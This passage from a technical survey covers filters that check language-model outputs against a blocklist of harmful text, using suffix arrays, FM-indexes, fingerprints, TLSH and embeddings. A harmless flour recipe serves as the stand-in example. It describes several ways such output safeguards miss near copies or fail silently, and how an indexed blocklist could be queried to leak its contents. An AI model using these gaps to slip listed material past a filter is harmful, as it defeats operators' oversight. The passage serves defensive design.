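| flour | 1 and 2 | flour |

Several of these matches are parts of longer ones. OLMoTrace goes through them from left to right and keeps a match only if it ends later than all the ones before it. It drops "warm water" and "water" because they end at the same word as "mix warm water", and it drops "add" because it ends at the same word as "then add". The remaining matches are "mix warm water", "then add" and "flour".

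Barmina and colleagues rebuilt this procedure and tested the lookup on 19,080 pieces of text, and it returned the correct longest match every time. They also wrote a faster version, SimpleTrace, which uses the fact that a match of ten tokens at one position guarantees a match of at least nine at the next. On their 52-terabyte index, SimpleTrace processed 64 copied texts in 7.4 seconds, while their reconstruction of OLMoTrace took 141 seconds.

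### OLMoTrace's scale, speed and rarity score

OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. In a test on 98 responses averaging 458 tokens, it took an average of 4.46 seconds per response to find the matches and fetch passages from the source documents. Disk reads take up most of this time. For every token of output, OLMoTrace runs a binary search on each of the index's 12 parts. Each search takes about 40 steps with two reads per step, so each token requires about 960 reads.

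A four-second delay is fine for a user who wants to explore where a sentence came from, but users would notice it before every answer. Searching a blocklist instead would avoid most of that delay. With 135 million tokens in a single index, each search takes about 27 steps, or 54 reads, all from memory. At a tenth of a microsecond per read, a search takes roughly 5 microseconds per token, about the same as the Bloom filter lookups in MemFree. This is an estimate, but the actual time would have to be a hundred times longer before users noticed.

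Even ordinary text produces many short matches in a corpus this large. Barmina and colleagues searched their models' training data for everyday sentences that don't occur in it, and the longest match for each sentence averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, though one reached 49. OLMoTrace therefore ranks its matches by how rare their words are. It multiplies together the share of the training data that each token in the match makes up. A low product means the match is long, contains unusual words, or both.

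OLMoTrace ranks matches by rarity, which it estimates by multiplying the frequencies of their words in a corpus. If common words such as "the" each make up 1% of the corpus, the five words in "it is one of the" give a product of one in ten billion. If rarer words such as "sourdough" each make up 0.001%, the three words in "knead sourdough overnight" give one in a quadrillion, so the shorter phrase ranks higher. OLMoTrace keeps only the rarest matches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the response, or 23 matches for a 458-token response.

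When Liu and colleagues switched OLMoTrace from ranking by length to ranking by this rarity score, the share of the top five documents that the language model GPT-4o judged relevant rose from 49.4% to 52.9%. But the score is less suited to a filter, because multiplying the shares treats each word as independent of its neighbours. "National Counterintelligence and Security Center" would get a very low score because its words are individually uncommon, even though the full name appears in many harmless documents. Counting the whole phrase in a benign reference corpus would test more directly whether it is common in harmless text.

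### What a filter would have to change

OLMoTrace shows users where the wording of an answer also occurs in the training data. It runs after the model has finished and doesn't block or change anything. It has no threshold, so an operator would have to add one to use it as a filter. Some of its rules make sense for a display but not for a safeguard.

OLMoTrace ends every match at a full stop or a line break. This keeps highlights tidy, but a filter that does the same can miss copied instructions, which often consist of short sentences. If a listed document reads "Mix the flour. Add warm water. Let it stand." and the model copies all of it, OLMoTrace finds three matches of three words each, and a filter with a threshold of eight words lets the copy through. SimpleTrace drops this rule so that it can follow code and lists across line breaks. When Barmina and colleagues compared the two tools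 on model outputs, dropping the rule accounted for 88% of the text that only SimpleTrace highlighted.

Another OLMoTrace rule merges overlapping matches into a single highlight without checking that the merged text occurs in the corpus. Suppose one listed document contains "mix the flour with warm water" and another contains "with warm water and soap". If the model writes "mix the flour with warm water and soap", OLMoTrace highlights all eight words, although the longest match is only six words. A filter that used this rule with an eight-word threshold would flag text that is in no listed document. SimpleTrace merges two matches only if the combined text is in the corpus.

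A filter would also have to drop the 5% limit, which keeps the screen uncluttered but could make the filter miss matches above its threshold. OLMoTrace also shows at most ten documents for each match. That is enough for a filter to act on, though a reviewer investigating a leak may want the full list.

The lookup has limits that changing these rules won't fix. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used infini-gram to count sentences from famous novels in two sets of training data. A curly quotation mark or a different line break prevented a match, so the counts were minimums. He also extended twelve passages word by word. Most kept the same count up to forty words, but a few lost nine tenths of their matches after about 25 words, where copies of the book began to differ in formatting. A paragraph of 140 words typically had no matches.

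A filter should search for the longest matching stretches of text rather than whole paragraphs, because a single difference prevents a whole paragraph from matching. The longest-match lookup still finds the unbroken stretches on either side of the difference. It works less well when differences are frequent, as in copied code with renamed variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace's matches break into short pieces on such code.

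Nik Khah also describes a failure that would be serious in a safeguard. If the index is offline or receives a badly formed query, it returns nothing, which looks the same as finding no match. Before each batch of searches, he looked up the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* and recorded no results if the count was zero. An operator could do the same by adding a harmless test sentence to the blocklist and searching for it regularly. If the search doesn't find the sentence, the service should hold back answers until someone repairs the index.

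### Compressing the index

A suffix array is larger than the text it covers. The FM-index, which Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini introduced in 2000, stores the same information in much less space but takes longer to search. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the FM-index to index 46 terabytes of web text.

The usual example is the word "banana", with each letter as a unit and a "$" to mark the end. The table lists the suffixes in sorted order as before, with "$" sorted before all letters, and shows the letter that comes before each suffix in the original word.

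| Row | Suffix | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | a |
| 2 | a$ | n |
| 3 | ana$ | n |
| 4 | anana$ | b |
| 5 | banana$ | $ |
| 6 | na$ | a |
| 7 | nana$ | a |

The table uses "$" for the first suffix, which has nothing before it. The right-hand column, "annb$aa", is called the Burrows–Wheeler transform. It contains the same letters as the original word in a different order, and software can recover the word from it.

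To search for "ana", the software works backwards from the last letter:

1. The suffixes that begin with "a" are in rows 2 to 4.
2. Of these, rows 2 and 3 have an "n" before them. Adding it gives the suffixes that begin with "na", in rows 6 and 7.
3. Both of those have an "a" before them. Adding it gives the suffixes that begin with "ana", in rows 3 and 4.

So "ana" occurs twice. The software can jump from one set of rows to the next because equal letters keep their order. The first "n" in the right-hand column is the letter that starts the first suffix beginning with "n", and the second "n" starts the second.

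The FM-index saves space in two ways. It replaces the original text with the right-hand column, stored in a code that uses fewer bits for common letters. It also stores only some of the positions in the suffix array (every 32nd in infini-gram mini) and computes the others as needed.

The resulting index is 0.44 times the size of the text. Xu and colleagues say this is 7% of the size of an ordinary suffix array, but they mean an array with an entry for every byte. Infini-gram's array is much smaller because it has one entry per token. Infini-gram's index for the 6.7 terabytes of text in the *SoftMatcha 2* tests was about 1.5 times the size of the text, so the FM-index would be about 30% of that size.

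The drawback is slower searches. Each letter of the query requires more reads from scattered places on the disk, so long queries take much longer than short ones. On the Pile, infini-gram mini counted a 10-character string in 0.1 seconds and a 1,000-character string in 4.8 seconds. On a 17-terabyte corpus, the longer search took 25 seconds. Showing the source text is also slow, because the software has to rebuild it one character at a time. Rebuilding a 3,000-character passage took 1.9 to 4.5 seconds, depending on the corpus.

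These delays rule out checking every answer against a compressed index of that size on disk. They matter much less for work done in advance, such as searching a huge benign reference corpus for the phrases in a blocklist and removing the common ones. The blocklist itself is small, so there is little reason to compress it.

### The word index for Apertus

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used a different kind of index for the training data of the language model Apertus. They indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens with Elasticsearch, a widely used search program that records where each word occurs. The index was 1.3 times the size of the text for English and up to 2.8 times for some other languages. Building and searching it took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the model.

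A word index allows looser searches than a suffix array. A fuzzy query matches words despite small differences in spelling. A logical query can find documents that contain "flour" and "overnight" but not "bread". A phrase query can allow a set number of extra words, so "warm water" also matches "warm tap water" if one extra word is allowed. Infini-gram can combine exact phrases with "and" and "or", but it has no fuzzy search.

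Besides offensive words, the researchers searched for 17 chemical names selected from a book on chemical weapons. These produced about 3 million hits in English and 580,000 in German, mostly for well-known substances with many ordinary uses. But some rare names with a clear link to weapons also appeared in substantial numbers in languages other than English, which suggests that an English-only blocklist corpus would miss relevant text.

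A hit for a chemical name doesn't show that the document contains instructions, so these counts are a poor measure of how much dangerous text the corpus holds. They do show that a word index is good for finding candidate documents for people to read, but it is less convenient for checking outputs. A phrase query looks for a phrase that someone has already chosen, so the software would have to cut each output into many phrases and search for each, whereas a suffix array finds the longest match directly.

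### Comparing them with a Bloom filter

| | Bloom filter | Suffix array | FM-index | Word index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match length | One fixed length | Any | Any | Any phrase, with gaps if wanted |
| Finds the source document | No | Yes | Yes, but slowly | Yes |
| Adding documents | Easy until the filter fills up | Build a small extra index | Build a small extra index | One at a time |
| Removing documents | Rebuild | Subtract or rebuild | Rebuild | One at a time |
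| Contains the harmful text | No, but guessing can recover some | Yes | Yes, in compressed form | Yes |

The Bloom filter's fixed length, n, matters most when an operator wants to adjust the threshold, because changing n means rebuilding the filter. With a suffix array, the operator can change the threshold at any time, or use a higher one for long technical documents than for short recipes.

Infini-gram's indexes are easy to extend. An operator who receives fifty new documents can index them separately and search both indexes. To remove documents, the operator can index them separately and subtract their counts from the total. Subtraction works for counting a phrase but not for the longest-match lookup, because the neighbour the lookup finds may belong to a removed document. For a blocklist, rebuilding the index is simpler. Barmina and colleagues needed about three hours to index 6.8 billion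 tokens on 16 processors, so a list of 135 million tokens should take a few minutes.

The main drawback of a searchable index is that it contains the harmful text. Infini-gram stores the tokens as numbers, but anyone with the model's vocabulary, which is often public, can turn them back into words. Software can also rebuild the original text from an FM-index. Anyone who steals either index therefore gets the entire collection in searchable form. Liu and colleagues warn that even OLMoTrace, which searches data that is already public, could make private, copyrighted or toxic material easier to find.

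An attacker may not need to steal the index. Given a phrase, Infini-gram can list every token that follows it in the corpus, with counts. Anyone who can send it these queries and knows the start of a listed document can read the rest one token at a time. A Bloom filter makes this harder because the attacker has to guess each token.

An operator can reduce the risk by combining a Bloom filter with a suffix array. The Bloom filter runs on every machine that serves the model, and the suffix array stays on one well-guarded machine that receives only the outputs the Bloom filter flags. That machine doesn't need to return any text, because the output filter can act on the match length and a document number.

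## Near matches: edit distance and text fingerprints

A suffix array finds the longest run of words that an output shares with a listed passage, but a single changed word can split that run in two. If a model writes "mix the flour with hot water and let it stand overnight", the longest match with the stand-in passage is six words, although ten of the eleven words are the same. Catching near matches requires a score that drops only slightly when the wording changes slightly.

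### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The software can count edits to words, tokens or characters. Turning "add warm water" into "then add hot water" takes two word edits, inserting "then" and replacing "warm" with "hot".

To find the smallest number reliably, the software fills in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the listed passage and the first j words of the output. If one text is empty, the only option is to insert or delete every word of the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other cell is the smallest of three values:

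- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes a word of the listed passage
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts a word of the output
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ

| | (nothing) | then | add | hot | water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| add | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| warm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| water | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The distance is in the bottom right corner. Both texts end in "water", so the software copies the 2 from the cell diagonally above.

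Two edits change a short sentence much more than a long page. Normalized similarity allows for this:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. Here it is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

A filter has to adapt the method, because a copied passage may sit in the middle of a long answer, and the rest of the answer would count as hundreds of insertions. The filter fills the top row with zeros so that a match can start anywhere in the output, and takes the smallest number in the bottom row so that the match can end anywhere. This reduces the distance in the example to 1, because "then" no longer counts as an edit.

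### Similar wording, different meaning

Adding "Never" to the start of the stand-in passage reverses its meaning, but this is only one edit in twelve words, so the similarity is still 0.92. Flagging the new sentence may or may not be a mistake, depending on the subject. A warning that includes a whole recipe still reveals the recipe, but ordinary safety advice also uses sentences that begin with "never".

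A faithful paraphrase can score lower than an unrelated sentence. "Combine flour and lukewarm water in the evening and leave them till morning" is 11 edits away from the stand-in passage, and its similarity is 0.15. "Take the dog with you and let it run outside" scores 0.45, because it has "the", "with", "and", "let" and "it" in the same order as the passage. Any threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would also catch the sentence about the dog.

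Edit distance works best on small errors that exact matching misses. The misspelling "huricanes", from the copied news article that an exact filter missed, is one character away from "hurricanes", which gives a similarity of 0.9. Software that compares whole words instead treats the misspelling as a different word, but that is only one edit in the whole article.

### Using exact search to narrow the field

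The table has a cell for every pair of words, which makes edit distance too slow to compute against a whole blocklist. Comparing a 458-token answer with the list of 135 million tokens from the earlier example would mean filling in about 62 billion cells. At a billion cells per second, the user would wait about a minute. Spreading the work over many processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the computing cost.

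Exact search can pick out the few passages worth comparing. Suppose a listed passage is 50 tokens long and the operator wants to catch any copy with up to four edits. The software cuts the passage into five pieces of 10 tokens. Each edit can change at most one piece, so four edits leave at least one piece intact. The software looks up every run of 10 tokens in the output. When it finds a listed piece, it fetches the full passage and computes the edit distance only against the text around the match.

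Three pieces are enough to find the stand-in passage after two edits: "mix the flour with", "warm water and let" and "it stand overnight". If a model writes "Blend the flour with hot water and let it stand overnight", the edits change the first two pieces, but the third still matches, so the software can use it to find the passage.

If 20 passages share a piece with the output, and the software compares each with about 60 tokens of the output, it fills in 60,000 cells. At the same speed as before, that takes 0.06 milliseconds.

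In general, tolerating e edits requires splitting the passage into e + 1 pieces, so the pieces get shorter as the tolerance grows. Allowing nine edits in a 50-token passage means pieces of only 5 tokens. Many of these will be everyday phrases that match by chance, and each chance match requires another comparison.

The guarantee holds only up to the chosen number of edits. If a model changes one token in each of the five pieces, the similarity is still 0.90, but no piece is left intact, so the software never compares the two texts. MemFree, the filter that suppresses one token at a time, tends to produce this pattern. Ippolito and colleagues found that the close copies it let through often differed from the original by about one token in ten, and many of them were lists of numbers. To check MemFree's output for near matches, an operator would need pieces shorter than the n-grams that MemFree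 blocks, because those n-grams can't appear in the output.

### Winnowing

Keeping only some of each document's n-grams saves space in a large collection, but the software has to choose the same ones from a document and its copy. If it keeps every fourth n-gram, one extra word at the start of the copy shifts all the positions, and the two selections may have nothing in common.

Another option is to keep the n-grams whose hashes are divisible by some fixed number. The choice then no longer depends on position, but a long stretch of text may happen to contain none. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing* (2003), found such gaps in web data that were much longer than an average web page. Their own method guarantees that there are no long gaps:

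1. Normalize the text and cut it into overlapping n-grams.
2. Calculate a hash for each n-gram.
3. Slide a window over the hashes, covering w of them at a time.
4. Keep the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie.
5. Store the hashes kept, with their positions. These are the document's fingerprints.

The stand-in passage has nine word 3-grams. Suppose their hashes are 62, 35, 81, 17, 54, 90, 28, 73 and 46. With w = 4, there are six windows. The smallest hash is 17 in the first four windows and 28 in the last two, so the software keeps two of the nine hashes.

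Now suppose a model writes "stir the flour with warm water and serve at once", and the hashes of its 3-grams are 70, 35, 81, 17, 54, 22, 64 and 39. The fingerprints are 17 and 22. The two texts share the six words "the flour with warm water and", which produce the same four hashes in both. Those four hashes fill a whole window, so the software has to pick 17 from each text.

If two texts share a run of at least n + w − 1 units, here six words, they share at least one fingerprint. A shared run shorter than n can't produce a shared fingerprint unless two different n-grams happen to have the same hash. The operator can therefore choose n to exclude common phrases, then choose w to set the length at which a copied passage is guaranteed to share a fingerprint with the original.

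Neighbouring windows usually have the same smallest hash, which keeps the number of fingerprints down. On random data, winnowing keeps about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes, or 40% when w = 4 and 2% when w = 100. Schleimer and colleagues proved that no method that selects hashes using only the contents of each window can keep less than 1.5/(w + 1) of them.

Schleimer and colleagues' method runs in MOSS, a service that teachers use to find plagiarism in programming assignments. They report that false positives there appear to be non-existent. Matching against harmful text could well produce more false positives, because such text shares names and standard phrases with harmless documents.

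### Jaccard similarity

A single shared fingerprint shows that two texts have some wording in common, but not how much. Jaccard similarity measures this by dividing the number of shared fingerprints by the number of distinct fingerprints across both texts. In the example, the texts share one fingerprint (17) out of three (17, 22 and 28), so the Jaccard similarity is 0.33.

The table compares five sentences with the stand-in passage. To keep the arithmetic simple, the Jaccard column uses all word 3-grams instead of a selection.

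| Output | Edit similarity | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Never mix the flour with warm water and let it stand overnight | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Mix the flour with hot water and let it stand overnight | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Let it stand overnight and mix the flour with warm water | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Take the dog with you and let it run outside | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Combine flour and lukewarm water in the evening and leave them till morning | 0.15 | 0.00 |

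Jaccard similarity drops further than edit similarity when one word changes, because that word belongs to three 3-grams. Swapping the two halves of the sentence lowers Jaccard similarity much less than edit similarity, because the swap takes ten edits but leaves most of the 3-grams intact. Jaccard similarity also separates the copies from the sentence about the dog, which edit similarity ranks above the reordered copy. Neither score detects the added "never" or the paraphrase.

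Jaccard similarity can be misleadingly low when one text is much longer than the other. If an output copies one page of a hundred-page manual, all 20 of its fingerprints may be among the manual's 2,000, but the score is only 0.01. A filter can avoid this by dividing the number of shared fingerprints by the number in the output alone, which gives 1.0, or by indexing the manual as separate passages.

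### HybridSourceTracker

The time winnowing takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of documents in the collection. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* describes a 2026 system, HybridSourceTracker, that avoids this by first using vector search to pick 100 candidates. Vector search represents each text as a list of numbers and finds the lists closest to that of the text being checked. The system then computes winnowing fingerprints for the candidates and ranks them by Jaccard similarity.

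The researchers indexed public program code, not harmful text. They cut fragments of different lengths from a collection of 100,000 code snippets and had the system find the snippet each fragment came from. They altered half of the fragments to imitate a programmer renaming variables. In those fragments, each word longer than three letters that occurred at least three times had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random string.

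The score is the mean reciprocal rank. A search scores 1 if the true source comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and 0 if it is missing. The table gives the averages as percentages. The researchers gave OLMoTrace, which searches for exact matches in a suffix array, a slightly harder test, applying the renaming step to every fragment.

| Fragment length in tokens | Vector search alone | Winnowing alone | HybridSourceTracker | OLMoTrace |
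|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.5 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| 15 | 21.9 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| 30 | 53.8 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 39.2 |
| 60 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 89.6 | 44.3 |
| 120 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 95.4 | 53.4 |
| 240 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 98.2 | 59.1 |
| 480 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 67.3 |

At 60 tokens, or about six lines of code, HybridSourceTracker scored 45 points more than OLMoTrace. The short pieces that OLMoTrace finds between renamed variables also occur in many other programs, but the fingerprints from the unchanged parts together still point to the right source. The harder test probably explains only a little of the gap, because HybridSourceTracker's average over all lengths fell only from 71.8 to 68.6 when the researchers raised the chance of replacement from 20% to 60%.

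Short fragments gave every method trouble. At 7 and 15 tokens, winnowing alone beat the combined system, because vector search often left the true source out of the 100 candidates and the second stage couldn't recover it. Doubling the candidates to 200 didn't improve the average score. A blocklist of a few thousand documents is small enough to search with winnowing alone, so an operator who cares about short passages could skip the vector search.

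The researchers also varied a setting that ignores very common fingerprints. Ignoring those found in more than 0.5% of documents gave the average of 71.8, and lowering the limit to 0.1% reduced it to 32.5. They used n-grams of only five characters, most of which are probably common, so a strict limit leaves little to match. A filter with longer n-grams should lose less, but an operator who removes common phrases from a blocklist ought to check how many known copies the filter still catches.

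These scores don't show how well the method would work as a filter. Every fragment in the test had a true source in the collection, whereas almost everything a model writes has no source in a blocklist, and a ranking has a top result even when nothing matches. When HybridSourceTracker ranked a wrong snippet first, a language model judge rated the snippet's similarity to the fragment at an average of 1.4 out of 5 for 7-token fragments and 2.6 for 480-token ones. Like OLMoTrace, the system has no threshold, and the researchers didn't measure how often harmless code would exceed one. They also left out copies with added, deleted or reordered statements, so the results cover renaming but not larger changes.

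### TLSH

Winnowing produces more fingerprints for a longer document, but TLSH (Trend Micro Locality Sensitive Hash) reduces a whole file to a single 35-byte code. Similar files have similar TLSH codes, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if one character of the file changes. *TLSH* (Oliver, Cheng and Chen, 2013) presented the method as a way to recognize variants of malicious software and spam.

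The software slides a five-character window over the text and takes six combinations of three characters from each window. From "flour", for example, it takes "flo", "flu", "flr", "fou", "for" and "fur". It hashes each combination to one of 128 counters and adds one to that counter. At the end, it ranks the counters by their totals, divides them into four equal groups and uses two bits to record each counter's group. Three more bytes hold a checksum, the approximate length of the text and some information about how the counts are spread.

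Replacing one character changes 18 of the roughly 18,000 combinations in a 3,000-character page, so very few counters move to another group. To compare two codes, the software adds up how many groups apart each pair of counters is, with an extra penalty when one is in the lowest group and the other in the highest, and then adds the differences in the remaining bytes. A total distance of 0 means the files are identical or nearly so, and unrelated files can be several hundred apart.

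Oliver and colleagues tested the method on malicious programs, fragments of web pages and altered copies of 79 text files:

| Files count as a match if the distance is below | Related pairs found | Unrelated pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.5% | 6.43% |
| 50 | 65.3% | 0.52% |
| 30 | 32.2% | 0.002% |

The last column gives the error rate for a single comparison, but a filter compares each text with every entry on the list. With 200 entries and a limit of 50, a harmless text would have about a 65% chance of at least one false match if the comparisons were independent. With a limit of 30, the chance would be about 0.4%, but the filter would miss two thirds of the altered copies.

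TLSH can still match a text after many scattered changes. The researchers made hundreds of cumulative random changes to the first 500 lines of *Pride and Prejudice*. TLSH still gave distances between 10 and 40 long after two older methods had scored the altered text as unrelated to the original.

It is much less suited to partial copies. If a model quotes one page of a long manual in an answer about something else, the answer's counts and length differ from the manual's. An operator would have to hash the manual in short passages and cut the output into pieces of similar size. The passages can't be very short, because Trend Micro's *TLSH* documentation gives a minimum of 50 bytes. The stand-in passage is only just above that, at 57 characters with its full stop, and changing one letter would alter about 6% of its combinations.

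### The shared list of extremist material

The best-known use of TLSH on harmful text is at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that technology companies set up in 2017. GIFCT runs a database of hashes that its members use to alert each other to terrorist and violent extremist material without sharing the material itself.

In 2021 the database covered only images and videos. GIFCT (2021) acknowledged that this left out attackers' manifestos, which usually circulate as PDFs. *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (Thorley, 2023) describes how GIFCT then began using TLSH on the text of PDFs containing manifestos or branded propaganda. At the time, the database covered about 280,000 distinct images, 90,000 videos and 200 text items.

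By the end of 2024, according to GIFCT (2025), the database had grown to about 330,000 images and shrunk to 78,000 videos, but it still had only about 200 text items. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) gives no newer counts. It's unclear whether TLSH is still in use. GIFCT's current description of the database mentions PDFs and manifestos, but the only similarity hashes it lists are PDQ for images and TMK for videos.

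Matches in the database help members find material to review, but nothing is removed automatically. Each company decides what to do under its own rules. Members can also record whether they agree with an entry, though only about 2% of the hashes had such feedback at the end of 2024.

This system screens what people upload, not what language models write. GIFCT says the members connected to the database, or in the process of connecting, deal mainly with user-generated content. Anthropic and GitHub joined the organization in 2025, but membership doesn't mean that a company checks its models' outputs against the database. The database would also be narrow for that purpose, since 76% of the hashes labeled by content type are for the glorification of terrorist acts and only 5% are for recruitment and instruction.

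Sharing hashes is safer than sharing the documents, but it has drawbacks. GIFCT describes the hashes as impossible to turn back into the original, but in 2023 Thorley mentioned signs that AI systems could reverse some kinds of hash. GIFCT members also delete original files when their retention periods end, and after that nobody can check whether the hash belonged on the list. An operator that keeps its blocklist only as hashes would have the same problem when someone disputes a match.

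### How many copies exact matching misses

Ippolito and colleagues estimated in 2022 how much copying researchers miss when they look only for verbatim matches. As in their MemFree experiment, the models continued passages from their training data. The researchers counted a continuation as a near copy if its BLEU score against the real text was above 0.75.

BLEU, a score from machine translation research, compares runs of one to four words in the output with a reference text. For each length, it calculates the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference. The score is the fourth root of the product of the four shares, lowered if the output is shorter than the reference.

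With no filter running, including near copies as much as doubled the count. In a separate test with passages that the models had probably seen often, a version of GPT-3 produced continuations above the cut-off for 30 of 42 open-source licences, 12 of 100 famous speeches and 7 of 77 openings of novels. These figures are for models from 2022 and earlier. Later studies routinely count near matches, as in the 2026 tests of *Anchored Decoding*.

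Ippolito and colleagues warn that the cut-off may overcount or undercount copies, and that a filter built on it could produce a significant number of false positives. Every example they read above 0.75 was clearly a copy, and so were some below it. This suggests that the cut-off produces more missed copies than false matches, at least for the kinds of text they examined.

The stand-in passage shows how both errors can arise. It scores 0.90 and counts as a near copy when "Never" is added to the front, but it scores 0.70 and doesn't count when "hot" replaces "warm". Longer passages can have a few more changes and still count. In a passage of 50 words, four well-separated substitutions leave a score of 0.79, but a fifth lowers it to 0.73, so a copy can go uncounted if the model changes one word in ten.

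## Matching by meaning with embeddings

Edit distance and fingerprints both miss the reworded flour recipe because they compare wording. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that HybridSourceTracker's vector search compares, can catch it because similar texts have embeddings that are close together. If an output's embedding is close enough to that of a listed passage, a filter can count the pair as a semantic match, even if their wording differs.

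### From text to numbers

An encoder is a neural network, like the language model, that produces embeddings. It starts with a list of numbers for each token and adjusts each list according to the surrounding tokens, so "stand" ends up with different numbers in "let it stand" and "a market stand". It then combines these lists into one, often by averaging them. This final list is the embedding, and it usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers.

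Developers train the encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training moves the embeddings of each pair closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

To calculate a · b, the software multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

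Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the encoder turned the stand-in passage into (4, 3) and its paraphrase into (3, 4). Then a · b is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Both embeddings have length 5, so their similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a sentence about tuning pianos had the embedding (3, −4), its similarity to the stand-in passage would be 0, because 4 × 3 and 3 × −4 cancel out.

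The encoder processes each text separately, so an operator can embed the whole blocklist corpus in advance. Only the output needs embedding while the user waits.

### Finding the nearest passage

The most reliable method is to compare the output with every passage on the blocklist, which is practical when the list is small. The thousand-book list from the earlier examples contains about 530,000 passages of 256 tokens, and one processor can compare a piece of output with all of them in under a second.

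For much larger collections, software uses approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only a small part of the collection. Malkov and Yashunin (2016) introduced a widely used method, HNSW, in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs*. It links each item to some of its near neighbours and arranges the links in layers. The bottom layer contains every item. With a typical setting, about one in 16 also appears in the layer above, one in 256 in the layer above that, and so on. The upper layers contain few items, so the links between them cover long distances.

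A search starts at a fixed item in the top layer. It moves to whichever linked item is closest to the query and repeats this until no linked item is closer. Then it drops down a layer and continues from the same item. The number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size.

This procedure can miss the true nearest item. Suppose the bottom layer links five passages in a chain from A to E, and their similarities to the output are 0.40, 0.62, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.93. A search that starts at A moves to B and then to C, where it stops because D is less similar than C. It never reaches E, so a filter with a threshold of 0.80 lets the output through.

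To reduce such failures, HNSW keeps several candidates in the bottom layer and follows the links of each. If it keeps two, it follows D's link as well and finds E. Keeping more candidates makes the search slower but more reliable.

Operators usually tune this setting to an average, which can hide bad results for individual queries, as *Towards Robustness* (2025) argues. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned HNSW and two other kinds of index to find 99% of the 100 nearest items on average. Between 5% and 19% of ordinary queries still missed at least two of the 100. When the queries differed in kind from the stored items, such as text queries used to search for images, 51% to over 99% of them missed at least two.

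A filter needs only one good match, so missing two items in 100 will often do no harm. But a model's chatty answers may differ a lot from the manuals on a blocklist, so an operator should tune the index on real outputs. Loh and Lee also built a search method that limits the chance of a bad result for every query, but each search took about 2.5 times as long as with HNSW.

### How much text to embed at once

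An embedding has the same number of entries whether it represents a sentence or a chapter. If a long, harmless answer contains one dangerous instruction, the harmless text mostly determines the embedding.

As a simplified example, suppose an answer's embedding is the average of the embeddings of its parts. The dangerous part has the embedding (1, 0), the same as the listed passage, and the harmless parts all have (0, 1). If half the answer is dangerous, the average is (0.5, 0.5) and its similarity to the listed passage is 0.71. If a tenth of the answer is dangerous, the average is (0.1, 0.9) and the similarity is 0.11.

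*Lost in a Single Vector* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this dilution by searching for long documents in which only a short passage was relevant. At 4,000 tokens, embedding the whole document worked as well as embedding it in chunks and averaging the results. At 32,000 tokens, the single embedding put the right document first in 8% of searches, compared with more than 64% for chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens. A filter can also skip the averaging and compare each chunk with the blocklist separately.

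Encoders also ignore any text beyond a maximum length (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026), so a dangerous passage near the end of a long answer might not affect the embedding.

Very short chunks, by contrast, can contain too little context to show what they are about. For example, "Let it stand overnight" could be about dough, paint or a marinade. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, chunks of 128 tokens gave a slightly lower average score than no chunking (61.2 against 63.4), while chunks of 1,024 tokens scored 81.9.

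The best chunk length depends on the material. In *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval*, Bhat, Rudat and colleagues (2025) searched for the chunk that contained the answer to a question. For short facts from Wikipedia, one encoder ranked the right chunk first 64% of the time with 64-token chunks and 39% with 1,024-token chunks. For technical support questions, its success rate rose from 5% with 64-token chunks to 61% with 512-token chunks. The technical answers averaged 47 tokens, so many probably didn't fit in one 64-token chunk.

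Instructions resemble the technical answers more than the short facts, which is a reason to avoid very short chunks. The exact size may matter less between the extremes. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found only weak correlations (0.08 to 0.18) between chunk size and success when the search covered a whole collection.

Overlapping chunks keep short passages from being cut in two. If a filter takes 100 tokens at a time and moves forward 50 tokens, any passage of up to 51 tokens fits inside at least one chunk. A 458-token answer needs nine embeddings. Overlap can double or triple the size of an index, according to *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026), so overlapping the chunks of the output takes less storage than overlapping those of the blocklist.

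### Same topic, different function

Suppose the flour recipe really were dangerous. A safety filter should then treat these four texts as follows:

| Text | Example | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Listed instruction | Mix the flour with warm water and let it stand overnight. | Block |
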